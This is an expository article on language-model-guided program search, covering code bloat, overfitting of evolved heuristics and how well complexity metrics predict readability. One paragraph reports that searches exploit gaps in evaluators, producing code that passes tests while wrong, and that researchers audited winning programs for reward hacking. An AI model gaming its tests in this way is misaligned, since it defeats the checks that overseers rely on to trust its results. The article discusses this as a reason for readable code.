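# Favouring short and simple programs in language-model program search

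## Program search with a language model

In LLM-guided program search, a large language model (LLM) writes candidate programs. A fixed piece of code, the evaluator, runs and scores each candidate, and the better ones go into later prompts as material for new attempts. The best-known systems are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind. Researchers have used them to improve bounds in pure mathematics, to assign jobs to machines in data centres and to speed up the training of language models. The output is source code that a person can in principle read, but how readable it is in practice depends a good deal on how people set up the search, because a score that measures only performance does not reward programs for being short or clear.

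### One cycle of the search

Online bin packing is a small problem that shows the whole loop. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before anyone knows what comes next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Versions of the problem turn up in cutting materials and scheduling computer jobs.

A common rule of thumb, called best fit, is to put the item where it leaves the least space. It can be written as a priority function, which scores every option so that a fixed greedy procedure can pick the one with the highest score.

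```python
def priority(item, bins):
    space_left = bins - item
    return -space_left
```

Here `bins` lists the free space in each bin that still has room for the item. Suppose the item has size 40 and three bins have 90, 60 and 42 units free. The item would leave 50, 20 or 2 units, so the priorities are −50, −20 and −2, and the item goes into the third bin. If no item is smaller than 20, the 2 units left in that bin can never be used, so a better rule may well exist.

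The evaluator has to give each candidate a numerical score. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. The evaluator uses the candidate function to pack 100 sequences of 120 items and counts the bins. It compares the count with a lower bound, a number of bins that no packing can go below even if all the items are known in advance, and converts the fractional excess e into a score of 1/(1 + e). Best fit uses 6.553% more bins than the bound, so it scores about 0.9385.

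At the start, the store of programs holds only best fit and its score. In each cycle, the system first draws a few good programs from the store and puts them into a prompt. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, which uses two. The prompt shows the lower-scoring function as version 0 and the higher-scoring one as version 1, followed by the header of a version 2 with no body. The language model fills in the body. In their tests, two functions worked better than one and adding more helped little, presumably because two are enough to show the model what good versions have in common.

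The evaluator then runs the new function in place of best fit. If the function crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid packing, the system throws it away. Otherwise the function goes into the store with its score, and a later cycle may draw it for another prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from the model. On OR1, a standard set of test instances that the search had not used, their evolved program needed 5.30% more bins than the lower bound, against 5.81% for best fit. On 100,000 items with sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling loads, the evolved program needed 0.03% more and best fit 3.79%. The heuristics plainly worked as packing rules, but researchers have since disputed how much anyone learned from them.

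### Islands and archives

A search that always built on its single best program would soon produce only small variations on one idea, so most systems keep a variety of programs to build on.

FunSearch divides its store of programs into islands, separate populations that all start from the same program. Both programs in a prompt come from one island, and the model's reply goes back to that island. Every four hours the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. The resets move effort away from stuck islands.

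Within each island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, so two bin packing rules with different code can belong to the same one. The system first picks a cluster with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature". At high T, weak clusters are picked nearly as often as strong ones, while at low T the top cluster is picked almost every time. T falls steadily as the island fills up and then jumps back, so the search alternates between sampling many clusters and concentrating on the best. The system then picks a program from the chosen cluster, giving shorter programs better odds.

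An archive stores programs sorted by their features as well as their scores. The usual design is MAP-Elites, a grid whose axes are features of the program, such as its complexity. A new program takes the cell that matches its features if the cell is empty or if it outscores the occupant. Peng and colleagues give each island such a grid and arrange the islands in a ring. Each island occasionally receives the best entries of its two neighbours, a step called migration. With complexity as one axis, a short program competes only with programs of about the same complexity, and the best of them survives even when a far longer one scores higher. The grid is meant to preserve variety, but it also keeps a simple candidate available at the end of the search.

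### Why people want to read the result

The plainest reason to favour short, simple programs is that people can check them more easily. InfoQ (2026), reporting on AlphaEvolve's commercial release, warned that a search will exploit anything the evaluator leaves out, for instance by producing fast code that is wrong in ways the tests do not catch. Reading the winning program can reveal such problems. For *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system that evolves parts of reinforcement learning algorithms, the researchers read every winning program and audited it for reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. Operators also need to understand a program so that they can fix it when it goes wrong. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a job-scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. They preferred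 AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which would have put a neural network in charge, partly because engineers can interpret, debug and predict a few lines of code.

People also read programs to learn from them, and the best evidence that this can happen comes from pure mathematics. A cap set is a set of points in a grid, with three values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. A number called the capacity measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. A FunSearch program raised the lower bound on the capacity slightly, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code, they noticed that it handled twelve coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the object it built and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the object unchanged. They then searched only among objects with that kind of symmetry, a far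 smaller space, and raised the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in twenty years, though the upper bound is 2.756. Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team, said of FunSearch's solutions, "When I study them, I learn something" (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023, *FunSearch*).

A third reason, which has grown with the systems, is that program search now designs some machine-learning methods and the software and hardware they run on. AlphaEvolve produced a rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications that made one key routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, the company's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of Google's AI chips. Srikanth,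 Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built an agent that rewrites its own code, benchmarks the modified versions and keeps the best. Engineers who cannot understand changes like these can judge them only by test results, and each new method becomes the starting point for the next.

All three kinds of reader need legibility, which is how well a competent person can work out from the code what a program does and why it works. Sometimes a reader can work out what a program does but only part of why it works. For each machine, Google's scheduling rule computes c, the share of the machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m, the same share for memory. It returns −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c equals m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use both resources in equal proportion.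 The first two terms make it favour machines with plenty to spare. Part of the reason it works is also clear, because a machine that runs out of memory while its processors sit idle wastes capacity. But the code can't show why these four terms, equally weighted, should beat Google's previous rule, because that depends on Google's workloads.

Plain code does not guarantee that a reader will understand a program's strategy. In *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced programmers and researchers examined a finished search with 50 programs. All of them read code fluently, but they consistently reported that the code and scores did not convey the strategy behind each program. Two found the language model's short descriptions of its edits the most helpful. The study tested whether people could follow a whole search, which is harder than studying one winning program at leisure.

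Simplicity often costs some performance, and the Pareto front is the standard way to lay out the exchange. It consists of the candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every objective while beating them on at least one. Take four invented packing rules:

| Rule | Lines of code | Excess bins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5.8% |
| B | 9 | 5.3% |
| C | 14 | 5.5% |
| D | 60 | 4.1% |

Rule B is shorter than C and packs better, so C is eliminated. A, B and D form the Pareto front because A is the shortest, D packs best, and B is shorter than D and packs better than A. Choosing among them means judging whether 1.2 percentage points of packing are worth another 51 lines to read.

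### From FunSearch to agents that experiment

FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines at most and optimised a single score. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and can optimise several scores at once. Its prompts include instructions, background literature and the results of earlier runs. The model usually returns edits rather than a whole new function, and each edit gives a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, because its underlying models are much stronger. But a reader may now have to read hundreds of evolved lines instead of about a dozen. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, and Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, promises them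 "human-readable, optimized code". OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are similar open-source systems developed outside Google.

The systems of 2026 give the language model more to do. In *CORAL* (2026), autonomous agents with a shared memory decide which earlier programs to look at and when to test a new one, and even a single such agent outperformed searches with fixed rules. Peng and colleagues kept the islands and the archive but let an agent run its own experiments between official evaluations. In one of their bin packing runs, the agent generated 400 sequences of items, ran best fit on them and found that bins with fewer than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. It then estimated how much space a bin with a given amount of room would end up wasting, and wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces that expected waste the most. The first program it submitted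 reduced the excess from 6.553% to 5.392%. On OR1, the final programs of such runs averaged 2.9% to 4.1%, depending on the language model, while the same system without experiments stayed above 5%. The idea behind the agent's rule can be stated in one sentence, unlike the ideas behind many evolved programs, but the rule also contains a table of 13 fitted values that no reader could derive by reasoning alone.

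It is less certain that the evolutionary apparatus is still worth using. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several kinds of search the same budget of 600,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on each of 40 programming-contest problems. The simplest form of refinement, in which the model revises one program at a time using its test results and periodically starts over, scored 158 points above their version of ShinkaEvolve, on a scale where most searches scored between 1,400 and 1,600. Programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, so the budget allowed only 27 tested programs per problem, compared with 54 for refinement. These results come from contest problems and small budgets, and may not hold for a search that runs for weeks on an open mathematical question. Researchers are also adding proof to testing.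 In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combine teams of agents with formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish that a program is correct. Such a proof can reduce how much the reader has to check, but it does not explain why the algorithm is fast.

All these designs allow a preference for simpler programs at the same few stages. Before the search, people can write most of the program themselves and leave only a small part for the search to fill in, as when they fix the packing procedure and evolve only the priority function. During the search, the system can favour the simpler of two stored programs when choosing which to build on, though a search that carries only one program forward offers less choice. The score can also include a penalty for complexity, and the prompt can include a request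 for simpler code. Afterwards, a person or another program can rewrite the winning program to make it simpler.

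## How programs grow during search, and whether the added code helps

Evolved programs tended to grow out of control long before language models began writing them. In genetic programming, an older form of program search, each program is a tree of operations and variables. Mutation makes a new program by replacing a randomly chosen branch with a random new one, and crossover does so by moving a randomly chosen branch from one parent into another. Unless something limits their size, the trees keep growing after scores have levelled off. Researchers use the term "bloat" for this growth in size without a matching gain in score. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes an extreme case, in which runs lasted up to 100,000 generations on a logic problem with only 64 possible inputs. Some programs grew past a hundred million nodes, though the growth did seem to have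 a limit.

LLM-guided searches also often lengthen their programs, and the reason matters to anyone who wants to read the result. Code that does nothing can be deleted without lowering the score, but if the added lines improve the score, a shorter program will perform worse.

### Why blind edits make programs longer

Part of a bloated program usually has no effect on its output, for instance a branch that adds zero or code behind a condition that never holds. One explanation of bloat, which goes back to Andrew Singleton, is that this idle code protects the working code from crossover. Suppose a tree has 10 working nodes and crossover cuts at a random node. If the tree also has 10 idle nodes, half of the cuts land in working code, but with 90 idle nodes the share falls to a tenth. Most changes to working code do harm, so a program with more idle code has more undamaged offspring, and they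 inherit the idle code.

*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) reports that idle branches tend to be small and to sit near the tips of the program tree. Replacing one with a branch of ordinary size therefore makes the program bigger without changing its score. Edits to idle code can't damage a program, but they can't improve it either, as *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out. Yet *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites evidence that removing idle code in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse.

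Langdon and Poli (1997) give a more general explanation in *Fitness Causes Bloat*. They evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail, with and without selection by score, and traced the growth to selection. Once better programs become rare, the search mostly finds programs that score the same as existing ones, and any given behaviour has many more long versions than short ones. Best fit, the bin packing rule, is an example. As a tree, `item - bins` has three nodes. Adding zero to `item`, to `bins` or to their difference gives three equivalent versions with five nodes. Doing this twice gives six versions with seven nodes, and three times gives ten with nine. Real languages have many other ways to add code without changing behaviour, so the true numbers rise much faster. A random edit that preserves the score is therefore more likely to lengthen the program than to shorten it.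 In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues also attribute bloat mainly to the exponential shape of the space of programs, although they designed edit operators that bloated considerably less.

Producing many short programs can lead to bloat. In a mathematical model from 2007, repeated crossover without selection produces a large share of very short programs. If a program needs some minimum size to score well, selection then removes the short ones, and the average size of the survivors rises.

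These explanations apply only in part to language models, because a model reads the program before changing it. It does not cut at random, so working code needs less protection, and it does not drift evenly through all the equivalent versions. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, good or bad. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a tiny language made for the purpose. The researchers counted structural forms, treating programs as the same if they differed only in details such as turning left instead of right. The median chain of mutations visited about 10 forms, while random branch replacement visited about 143. The number of forms depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached as many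 as 225.

Programs likely grow because language models add a case, a phase or a correction when a prompt asks for an improvement, and a score that ignores length does not reward removing code. The greater number of possible long programs does not by itself lead a model to write longer ones.

### What the searches add

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents and analyses EvoTrace, the fullest record of how these searches change their code. The dataset contains 121 runs of 100 search steps each, covering four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks. Six of the tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, or placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem). The other ten are optimisation problems in C++ from AtCoder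 programming contests.

In the mathematics runs, the median best program ended with 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. In the contest runs, which started from large programs that the search refined in place, both ratios stayed close to 1.0. A one-third increase in lines is mild by the standards of genetic programming, though 100 steps may be too few for more severe growth. The added constants are a bigger problem for readers than the added lines, because a reader can seldom tell why a threshold is 0.37 and not 0.4.

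Few of the edits in a run contribute to the final best program. The line of descent from the starting program to the final best one had a median of six steps in mathematics and four in the contests. Most of the remaining search effort went into branches that the search stopped extending.

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort every edit into nine overlapping types. Changes to constants were the most common, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of a score gain were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same computation more efficient. Adding or removing a software library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but this was the only label on which the model and a human annotator failed to agree. Deleting code sometimes coincided with a gain too. In one run on a Heilbronn problem,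 an edit removed the final phase of the optimisation, changed several constants and raised the score by 0.067. Because the edit made both changes at once, the deletion's share of the gain is unknown.

Much of the added code was not new. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five steps before. One run on a Heilbronn problem changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few steps later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of such lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues call the restored lines byte-identical, but according to their appendix the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Repeatedly deleting and restoring a line does not make the program longer. This pattern fits what Gurkan and colleagues saw when models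 mutated programs with no score to guide them.

Since so much of the work goes into adjusting numbers, Pelleriti and colleagues tested how far plain tuning could replace it. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick out constants worth adjusting (a median of six per program), and left the rest of the code unchanged. They then tuned the constants with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try, and allowed it 24 calls to the evaluator. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score from the entire run, and the tuned score was at least as good for 13. In the most striking case, a Heilbronn run reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

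On these mathematics tasks, tuning the constants of an earlier program achieved most of what the late edits gained, without any new code. Someone who wants a readable program could stop the search earlier, keep a program with a good structure and tune its constants. The late edits may still have helped, because only the intermediate program was tuned in this comparison, and the final program might score higher again if it were tuned too. Tuning also leaves as many unexplained constants in the program as before.

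Another of their tests suggests that the exact code matters less than one might think. For 36 cases in which a run had found a new best program, they sent the same prompt to a model ten more times each. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but the median reply reached 76% of its score. The same prompt therefore produces many different programs that achieve much of the original's score, and some will be easier to read than others.

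### Longer programs and better scores

Van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues found in *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) that code tends to get longer with repeated prompting. They analysed programs from two families of LLM-guided search, LLaMEA and EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), on three tasks: black-box optimisation (finding the lowest value of a function when one can only try points and see the results), online bin packing, and the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). They measured size mainly in tokens (the individual names, numbers and symbols in the code). The growth was clearest in the LLaMEA runs that used GPT-4o.

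The study computed rank correlations between program complexity and performance, which are +1 when the more complex of two programs always scores higher and −1 when it always scores lower. The correlations for the most influential complexity measures were positive for black-box optimisation and bin packing and negative for the travelling salesperson problem. The sign could also change within a task. In black-box optimisation, more deeply nested code tended to score better when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the programs and worse when GPT-4o did.

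Program size and score can both rise over the course of a search, so a positive correlation between them does not show that a length limit would lower scores. If every round added one useful line and nine idle ones, the longest programs would always be the best and the correlation would be a perfect +1, yet a limit that squeezed out only the idle lines would not lower the score. The negative correlation is just as hard to interpret. On the travelling salesperson problem, one version of LLaMEA found a nearly optimal program within the first 20 evaluations and never improved on it, so every later program could at best equal it, whatever its length. A length limit also changes what the model writes, and a correlation among programs written without a limit cannot measure that effect.

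Running the same search with and without length control would show whether the added code helps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this comparison in *LLM-Meta-SR*. Their search evolves a component for symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits data. The component decides which candidate formulas to build on next. To control length, they prompted the model for at most 30 lines and considered length as well as score when choosing which programs to keep. The table gives the median best score, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the length of the code. "Expert advice" means the prompt described what a good component should do.

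| Language model | Expert advice | Score with control | Score without | Lines with control | Lines without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | 0.84 | 0.84 | 43 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | 0.75 | 0.75 | 41 | 222 |
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50 | 124 |
| GPT-5 Mini | no | 0.81 | 0.80 | 36 | 211 |

Without length control, the programs were about two to six times as long, and the extra lines brought no measurable improvement. This is better evidence than any correlation, but it is limited. Each figure is the median of three runs, except the 222-line result, which comes from the only run of its kind to finish within 24 hours. Turning off length control also changed the rule for which programs survive, so length control was not the only difference. The control was also loose, since even the controlled programs exceeded the 30 lines requested in the prompt. A stricter limit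 might make the programs perform worse.

Code may get shorter as it improves. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved Python programs for LunarLander, a simulation in which the program fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a landing pad. With about 45 calls to the language model, the average reward was 66.6 and 40% of landings succeeded. With about 200 calls, the reward was 143.6 and 70% succeeded. They report that the code shrank from 80 lines to 59 over the same stretch because the later rounds removed redundant logic. However, their results table lists the programs from the 45-call runs at 30 to 50 lines, which would mean the code grew. If the 80-line figure is right, this is a useful counterexample to the pattern of programs growing during search, but it comes from only one benchmark.

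### Whether longer programs overfit

People also distrust long programs because they expect them to overfit, that is, to pick up quirks of the cases used in the search and do worse on new ones. But programs can overfit without getting longer. In the EvoTrace contest runs, the programs hardly changed in size. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs from 30 of these runs on the private tests that AtCoder uses for its final ranking. In nine runs, the search had raised the public score while the private result got worse. Both improved in another nine, and the private result did not change in the other 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming* had already noted that removing bloat does not necessarily remove overfitting, or the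 other way round.

The rules evolved for bin packing are public and short enough to compare line by line. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved rules and five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, far more than the rules' makers had used. Best fit, a hand-made rule, came first, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and it lost on only two datasets. A FunSearch rule evolved on instances like those in OR1, the benchmark on which it had beaten best fit, came second. The FunSearch rule evolved on Weibull-distributed items came last, averaging 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, although it had nearly matched the bound on items of that kind.

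Length does not explain this ranking. The second-place rule is a list of thresholds more than 20 lines long. It gives a bin 3 points if the item would leave at most 3 units free, 2 points for at most 5, 1 point for at most 7, and slightly less than 1 point for more than 7. The last-place rule is a formula of fewer than ten lines, while another short formula, from EoH's developers, came fourth. Simplicity is not enough by itself either. Next fit, a hand-made rule that keeps only one bin open at a time, is about as simple as a packing rule can be, and it came ninth.

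The instances used during the search mattered more. Sim and colleagues generated 900 new instances whose items all had sizes between 20 and 100, the same range as in the training data of two of the FunSearch rules. Each instance had a single winning rule. On the instances it did not win, one of those FunSearch rules came within 1% of the winner 28% of the time, compared with 12% for best fit. On the 12 varied datasets the same rule was far down the ranking, so its good performance on one kind of packing problem did not carry over to others. Adjusting the constants did not help either. When Sim and colleagues tuned the evolved rules on fresh instances of the kind each rule came from, average performance on the wide benchmark changed by between −2.5% and +0.9%. This does not contradict the EvoTrace result, because in a mathematical construction the score is the goal itself, so a tuned program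 with a higher score has found a better arrangement. A packing rule, however, has to work on new items.

Judging from its code, the short formula probably failed so badly because its choices depend on the unit of measurement, and bin capacities in the 12 datasets range from 50 to 1.5 million units. The formula adds up terms that divide by the item's size, by its square and by its cube. Multiplying every size by ten leaves the packing problem unchanged, but it makes the first of these terms ten times as large, leaves the second the same and shrinks the third to a tenth. The threshold list also depends on the unit, because it contains fixed numbers, but it fails less badly. When bins are very large, nearly every placement leaves more than about 20 units, so nearly every bin gets the same score of 0.99. If ties go to the first bin in the list, the rule then uses the first bin with room, which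 is a respectable hand-made rule called first fit.

A reader can see all this in the threshold list within a few minutes. The formula is much harder to follow, partly because its last step subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. The threshold list has more than twice as many lines, but it is more reliable and easier to understand.

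## Measuring how simple a program is

A search may test thousands of programs, far too many for anyone to read and rate, so it needs a numerical measure of complexity to favour simple ones. A tool computes this number from the program's text or from its syntax tree, which shows which operations apply to which values. Such a number can mislead, as in the earlier example of the two FunSearch packing rules. It is also less reliable in a search than when a programmer uses it, because the search keeps any change that lowers the number, whether or not the change helps a reader.

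### Counting text

Characters and lines are the easiest things to count. The two functions below implement the same packing rule: best fit with a penalty of 100 for leaving a gap too small for any item.

```python
def priority(item, bins):
    space_left = bins - item
    wasted = (space_left > 0) & (space_left < 20)
    return -space_left - 100 * wasted
```

```python
def priority(i,b):s=b-i;return-s-100*(0<s)*(s<20)
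```

The readable version has four lines and 142 characters, including spaces and line breaks. The dense version has one line and 49 characters, so a search that minimised either count would choose it. But it no longer includes the name `wasted`, from which a reader could tell why the number 20 matters.

A token count treats every name, number and symbol as one unit, whatever its length, so shortening names does not reduce it. Leaving aside line breaks and indentation, the readable version has 33 tokens and the dense one 31. A token count still penalises naming an intermediate result, because that takes an extra name, an equals sign and a later use of the name. Counting the nodes of the syntax tree ignores brackets and layout as well as the length of names. Both counts treat all operations alike, so a sine adds no more than a plus sign.

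Counting numeric constants penalises unexplained thresholds, which do trouble readers of evolved programs. A program can avoid the penalty by getting its numbers from somewhere else. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The programs take their fitted numbers from a separate list of parameters, which had the same length for every program. The BIC, a standard statistical criterion, penalises a model with k fitted parameters and n data points by k ln n. Since k and n never changed, every program would have received the same penalty, and the researchers used Halstead effort to measure interpretability instead.

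Another option is to compress the program with a tool such as zip and count the bits in the result. The idea comes from information theory, where the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute that length in general, and a compressor gives only a rough upper estimate. Repeated code adds little to the compressed size, so a search could paste the same block ten times and barely change the measurement. For programs of a few dozen characters, the fixed overhead of the compressed format can outweigh any saving.

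None of these counts includes the code inside library calls. A call to a numerical optimiser takes a handful of tokens but may run thousands of lines of code that the reader never sees. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, give an example of four lines of Java that fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. The names are clear, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookies might fail or return nothing. Still, library calls often make programs easier to understand. Most programmers understand a call to `sorted` faster than a hand-written sorting routine. A textual measure can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the reader already knows.

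### Counting paths

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a program. For an ordinary function, it equals the number of decision points, such as loops and `if` statements, plus one. Programmers commonly treat a value of 10 as a sign that a function should be split up.

Cyclomatic complexity is easy to get around with arithmetic. Both packing functions above have a complexity of 1, although they treat small gaps differently from large ones. Instead of using an `if`, they multiply 100 by a comparison, which counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. A search that penalised the number of paths could improve a program's score by turning plain conditions into formulas of this kind. It would also have favoured the wrong FunSearch rule in the bin packing comparison, since each entry in the threshold list adds a path and the formula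 has no branches.

SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to deal with some of these faults. It adds one for each break in the straight-line flow, plus one for each level of nesting around it. A loop containing an `if` has a cyclomatic complexity of 3, and so does a `switch` statement that chooses between two named values and a default. Cognitive complexity also gives the first example 3, one for the loop and two for the nested `if`, but it gives the `switch` only 1. That fits the intuition that a flat list of cases is easy to read. Cognitive complexity still doesn't count arithmetic that replaces a branch.

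### Halstead's measures

In the 1970s Maurice Halstead proposed a family of measures that depend on how varied a program's vocabulary is as well as on its length. They divide the tokens into operators, such as `+` and `*`, and operands, which are the variables and constants. Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N1 and N2 the total numbers including repeats. Then:

- volume V = (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)
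- difficulty D = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)
- effort E = D × V

Volume is the total number of bits needed to identify every token in a program. If the program draws its tokens from a vocabulary of 16, each one takes log2(16) = 4 bits. Difficulty rises with the number of different operators and with how often the program reuses each operand.

The expression `a*b + a*b` has three operators, two of them distinct, and four operands, two of them distinct. Its volume is 7 × log2(4) = 14 and its difficulty is (2/2) × (4/2) = 2, so its effort is 28. The equivalent `2*a*b` uses one operator twice and has three distinct operands. Its volume is 5 × log2(4) = 10 and its difficulty is (1/2) × (3/3) = 0.5, so its effort is 5.

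| Measure | `a*b + a*b` | `2*a*b` |
|---|---|---|
| Characters without spaces | 7 | 5 |
| Tokens | 7 | 5 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 7 | 5 |
| Constants | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Halstead volume | 14 | 10 |
| Halstead difficulty | 2 | 0.5 |
| Halstead effort | 28 | 5 |

The two expressions differ by a factor of 5.6 in effort but only 1.4 in size. Counting constants ranks them in the opposite order, because the tidier expression contains a 2.

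Effort can fall when a repeated constant is replaced with a new one. For `0.4*a + 0.4*b`, the volume is 7 × log2(5), about 16.3, and the difficulty is 4/3, so the effort is about 21.7. Changing the second constant to give `0.4*a + 0.37*b` adds a distinct operand, which raises the volume to 18.1 but lowers the difficulty to 1, so the effort drops to 18.1. A search that minimises effort can therefore favour two slightly different constants where one would do, leaving the reader with two numbers to explain. Halstead's measures also ignore nesting and treat a library call like any other token.

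The values also depend on counting conventions. In *A New Approach to Characterising Optimisation Problems Using Programmatic Representation*, Gallagher and Malan (2026) computed the volume of a function that sums the squares of a list of numbers. They got 82 bits for a Python version, counting keywords and brackets as operators. For a C version, one tool gave 208 and another 268 because they split the code into tokens differently. They also computed the entropy of the Python version, which counts fewer bits for more common tokens, and got 79 bits. The two Python results are close enough that volume, the simpler measure, will usually do, but effort or volume figures from different studies are comparable only if the language and tool match.

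### Testing the measures on readers

Scalabrino and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of whether any of these measures predict how well people understand code. Their 63 participants, mostly students but including 13 professional developers, each read up to eight of 50 Java methods from real projects. Participants clicked a button when they had understood a method or given up. Those who reported understanding it then answered three questions about it with the code hidden. The team compared the 444 evaluations with 121 metrics, including line counts, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and measures of the documentation and the reader's experience.

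The researchers used Kendall's τ, a correlation equal to the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The strongest correlations had a magnitude of about 0.16. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.16 means that the metric orders 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. In one of these correlations, readers unexpectedly did worse on methods whose wording was more coherent. Of the 73 metrics left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, 51 showed no correlation with any measure of understanding.

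Differences between readers may be part of the reason. Scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person, and a metric computed from the code alone can't account for differences between readers.

Measures of size do somewhat better in a brain-imaging study. Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, put 19 students in a scanner and gave them up to 60 seconds per program to work out what 16 short Java programs would print. The researchers also recorded how far activity fell in a brain region that quietens when people concentrate, and afterwards asked the students to sort the programs by complexity. The table gives Kendall's τ for four measures. "Data flow" counts the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses the value, and "Halstead" is the Halstead measure the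 researchers used for vocabulary.

| Measure | Correct answers | Response time | Brain activity in the region | Students' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.46 | 0.22 | −0.39 | 0.16 |
| Halstead | −0.45 | 0.24 | −0.42 | 0.20 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Data flow | −0.41 | 0.26 | −0.29 | 0.16 |

Longer programs with more vocabulary and data flow led to more wrong answers, while the number of paths (cyclomatic complexity) made no visible difference. However, cyclomatic complexity ranged only from 3 to 8, and it might matter more at higher values. With only 16 programs, chance alone often produces a τ of 0.2, so the figures for time and ratings mean little.

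Some programs in the experiment were harder for students than their scores suggested. A hurricane classifier and a program that sorts four numbers both had 17 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 7. Every student got the classifier right, in 21.5 seconds on average, but only 79% got the sorting program right, and it took them 41.4 seconds. The sorting program did score higher on data flow (61 against 13) and Halstead (30 against 9). But a program that averages an array, also 17 lines long, scored low on all the other measures, and only 47% of the students got it right.

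Cognitive complexity has the best published support. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled ten studies with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations by readers. The measure had a correlation of 0.54 with the time readers took, which leaves about 70% of the variation in reading time unexplained. Correlations in the nine studies that recorded time ranged from −0.03 to 0.94. The measure's correlation with people's ratings of how understandable the code was was −0.29, and its correlation with correct answers was only −0.13. Correctness may be less strongly correlated than time because readers slow down on hard code until they are sure of the answer. Data from an earlier scanner study, with 12 programs, showed no correlation with brain activity.

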